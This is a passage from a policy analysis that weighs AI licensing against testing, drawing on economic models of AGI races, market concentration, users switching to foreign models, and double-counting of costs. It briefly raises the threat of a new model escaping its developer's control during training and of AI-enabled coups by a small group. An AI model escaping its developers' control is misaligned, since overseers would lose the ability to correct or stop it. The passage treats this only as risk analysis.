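With μ and enmity (e) both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance drops to zero for two teams but only to 60% for five.

More teams can also make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, the weakest teams cut the most corners, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five. But with μ at 1, where cutting corners matters more, it rises from 56% with two teams to 72% with five.

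*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt them anyway.

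This supports limiting the number of rivals, but not every restriction on them. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, when there are few firms, giving them more resources can improve safety because they can spend more on both safety and speed. Limiting their computing power could therefore reduce safety. A cautious new competitor, such as a public project that puts safety before speed, can also make the race safer.

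Gan puts numbers on a similar race, assuming that three labs at full speed have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. With two labs the chance falls to 53%, and with four or five it rises to 81%. As the number of labs grows, each lab bears a smaller share of the danger it creates and has more rivals to take business from.

But Gan finds a much larger effect from slowing every lab down. If one rule limited research at all three labs to the level that suited them best as a group, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6% without excluding any lab, compared with 57% if only one lab slowed down that much. A waiting period that applies to every leading lab is closer to Gan's common rule than a licence that keeps out a newcomer and lets the others keep racing.

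A rule that raises safety spending without limiting speed would reduce the risk less. In Gan's calculations, raising every lab's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing lowers the risk from 75% to 54%. Part of the benefit disappears because labs have less reason to hold back when the race is safer. A testing mandate could lose some of its benefit in the same way, although Gan doesn't model one.

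Two rivals may also restrain themselves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms race when the danger to themselves is low and hold back when it is high. For dangers in between, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities before releasing them, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

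That is an argument for disclosure, but Armstrong and colleagues found that information made the race in their model more dangerous. With two teams, μ at 2 and enmity at 1, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own and 42% if everyone knows everything. The teams choose a safety level once and can't respond to each other later. Frontier labs release models repeatedly and watch one another closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems more realistic on this point.

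The similarity of rivals' technology also matters. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms deciding whether to release an AI product now or test it first. The firms are more likely to release too early if being first wins more customers and if their technologies share the same risks. Competition can also make them too cautious, with each waiting to learn from the other's release. Choi and colleagues assume a firm can withdraw an unsafe product, so their results apply better to a faulty closed model than to an open-weight model or an irreversible disaster.

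In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development at varying levels of risk. The experiment points to falling behind as a cause of unsafe choices. A newcomer usually starts behind, so it may be under more pressure to cut corners than the leader. But people playing a game have much less to lose than a company's founders.

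For everyday faults, competition can improve safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that competing firms that build on the same AI model generally invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profits. That model's developer may still invest too little, because it doesn't collect the full value of its safety work. The paper doesn't cover catastrophes. Customers may leave a travel agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice, but they can't easily tell which developer is most likely to cause an epidemic.

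### Can too few rivals be dangerous?

Concentration creates its own risks, including the shared flaws that Narayanan and Kapoor warned about. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which concerns financial firms, adds that each firm may have had good reason to choose the same model. The UK's Financial Policy Committee has identified dependence on a few suppliers as a possible risk to the financial system.

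Having more suppliers doesn't guarantee protection, because competing models trained on similar data may share a weakness. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that developers train their models on much of the same data. The *International AI Safety Report* found little research on predicting failures from shared weaknesses, so an agency has no good way to estimate how much safety another supplier would add.

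Concentration may also reduce outside scrutiny. If a licensing requirement removed American open-weight models from the market, university researchers would have fewer models to study and might find fewer dangerous flaws.

A market with one developer also produces fewer attempts to solve a safety problem. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers moving most of the largest training runs from perhaps four projects to one run by the US and its allies, and acknowledges that this could reduce the variety of approaches. If the remaining project were wrong about how to control its models, no other project at the frontier would be trying a different approach.

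The most serious concern is concentration of power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a company or country at the frontier could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how a small group with highly advanced AI could carry out a coup that once required many human conspirators. A licence could restrain such a group, but it could also remove the group's rivals or give officials a way to favour one company.

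These arguments are hard to compare with the race models because few of them are quantified. They also depend on how concentrated the market becomes. Going from six labs to five would probably make a coup only slightly easier, but going down to one could make it much easier.

### How the effect on risk changes the ranking

In the example, a licence removes 35% of the risk. Weaker competition could raise or lower the remaining 65%. The table below shows licensing's annual net benefit in both cases, in billions of dollars, after subtracting the competition loss. It assumes that testing doesn't affect competition enough to change the risk.

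| Effect of weaker competition on the remaining risk | Licensing, $10 billion expected loss | Licensing, $100 billion expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 7% | 1.8 | 37.4 |
| No change | 1.3 | 32.8 |
| Rises by 10% | 0.7 | 26.3 |
| Rises by 25% | −0.3 | 16.6 |
| **Testing, for comparison** | **1.5** | **19.5** |

The 7% fall is roughly what Gan finds when the number of labs drops from four to three. When the expected loss is $10 billion, that fall is enough to make licensing rank first again, and even a fall of just over 3% would be enough.

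If the expected loss is $100 billion, licensing stays ahead unless weaker competition raises the remaining risk by more than about 20%. At still higher levels of danger, the break-even rise approaches 23%:

15% ÷ 65% ≈ 23%

Licensing removes 15 percentage points more of the original risk than testing does, and leaves 65% of it. If concentration raised that remaining risk by more than 23%, testing would be better no matter how costly a catastrophe might be. Competition's effect on risk therefore still matters when the danger is great enough to make its effect on prices unimportant.

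A licence that excluded one lab but left four or five serious competitors probably wouldn't raise the risk by 23%, and might even lower it slightly if the race models are right. If only one developer remained, the risk could rise by more than 23%, though nobody can measure the chance of an abuse of power well enough to be sure. An agency should therefore estimate how many labs would remain before deciding whether lost competition counts for or against a licence.

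### Users who switch to foreign or open models

A US rule reduces risk less if users move to models it doesn't cover, such as Chinese open-weight ones. If those models have weaker safeguards, the switch could increase risk.

Suppose switching cancels part of the 35% risk reduction from licensing but doesn't affect testing. Without counting competition losses, licensing must reduce risk by at least 27% to match testing, and it falls short if switching cancels 23% of its effect. With competition losses included and an expected loss of $100 billion, licensing needs to reduce risk by only 21.7%, so switching would have to cancel 38% of its effect before testing ranked higher.

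Switching to foreign models matters a great deal if the danger is misuse of abilities those models already have. It matters much less if the danger is that a new American model will escape its developer's control during training, because a licence could prevent that training run regardless of what users could download from China.

Switching also makes the competition loss smaller, because it limits how far incumbents can raise their prices. Suppose it halves the competition losses from both options and cancels 10% of licensing's effect on risk:

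- Licensing: $3.15 billion − $1.0 billion − $0.6 billion = $1.55 billion
- Testing: $2.0 billion − $0.3 billion − $0.1 billion = $1.6 billion

The options are nearly tied. An agency would underrate licensing if it counted only the lost safety, and overrate it if it counted only the lower prices.

Sales that US developers lose to foreign competitors can add another cost. If American buyers moved $1 billion of spending from US developers with a 40% margin to a foreign developer, the US developers would lose $400 million in profit. An analysis from the US perspective would include that loss but not the foreign developer's gain. If the buyers switched to a free open-weight model, the foreign developer might gain almost nothing, and the buyers' savings would offset some or all of the loss.

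Foreign developers might also respond to a slower American industry by speeding up or slowing down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that critics of regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. Gan's figures don't settle that dispute because they cover only a domestic race.

### Counting the same loss twice

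A startup can pay to comply with a rule or stay out of the market because of it, but an agency shouldn't count both a compliance cost and a loss of competition for the same startup. Suppose ten startups would each lose $30 million while waiting for a licence, and four of them decide not to enter. The direct cost is $180 million for the six that wait. The effect of the other four staying out counts as a loss of competition. If the agency also includes $120 million in waiting costs for those four, it overstates the cost of the licence.

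Higher prices can cause the same mistake. If developers spend $300 million on compliance and recover it through higher prices, the agency should count the $300 million once, rather than as a loss to both developers and buyers. It should then add the value of any purchases that people give up because of the higher prices.

An error of this size could change which option ranks first in the example. If $0.3 billion of licensing's $1.2 billion competition loss were compliance spending already counted in its direct cost, the correct loss would be $0.9 billion. Licensing's net benefit would then rise from $1.3 billion to $1.6 billion, putting it ahead of testing again.

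Safety effects can overlap too. If experts estimate that a licence would reduce risk by 35%, some may already have assumed that fewer labs would race. Adding Gan's 7% to their estimate would count that benefit twice. The agency can avoid this by asking experts how much a licence would reduce risk if the number of labs stayed the same, and then asking separately what would happen if some labs stayed out.
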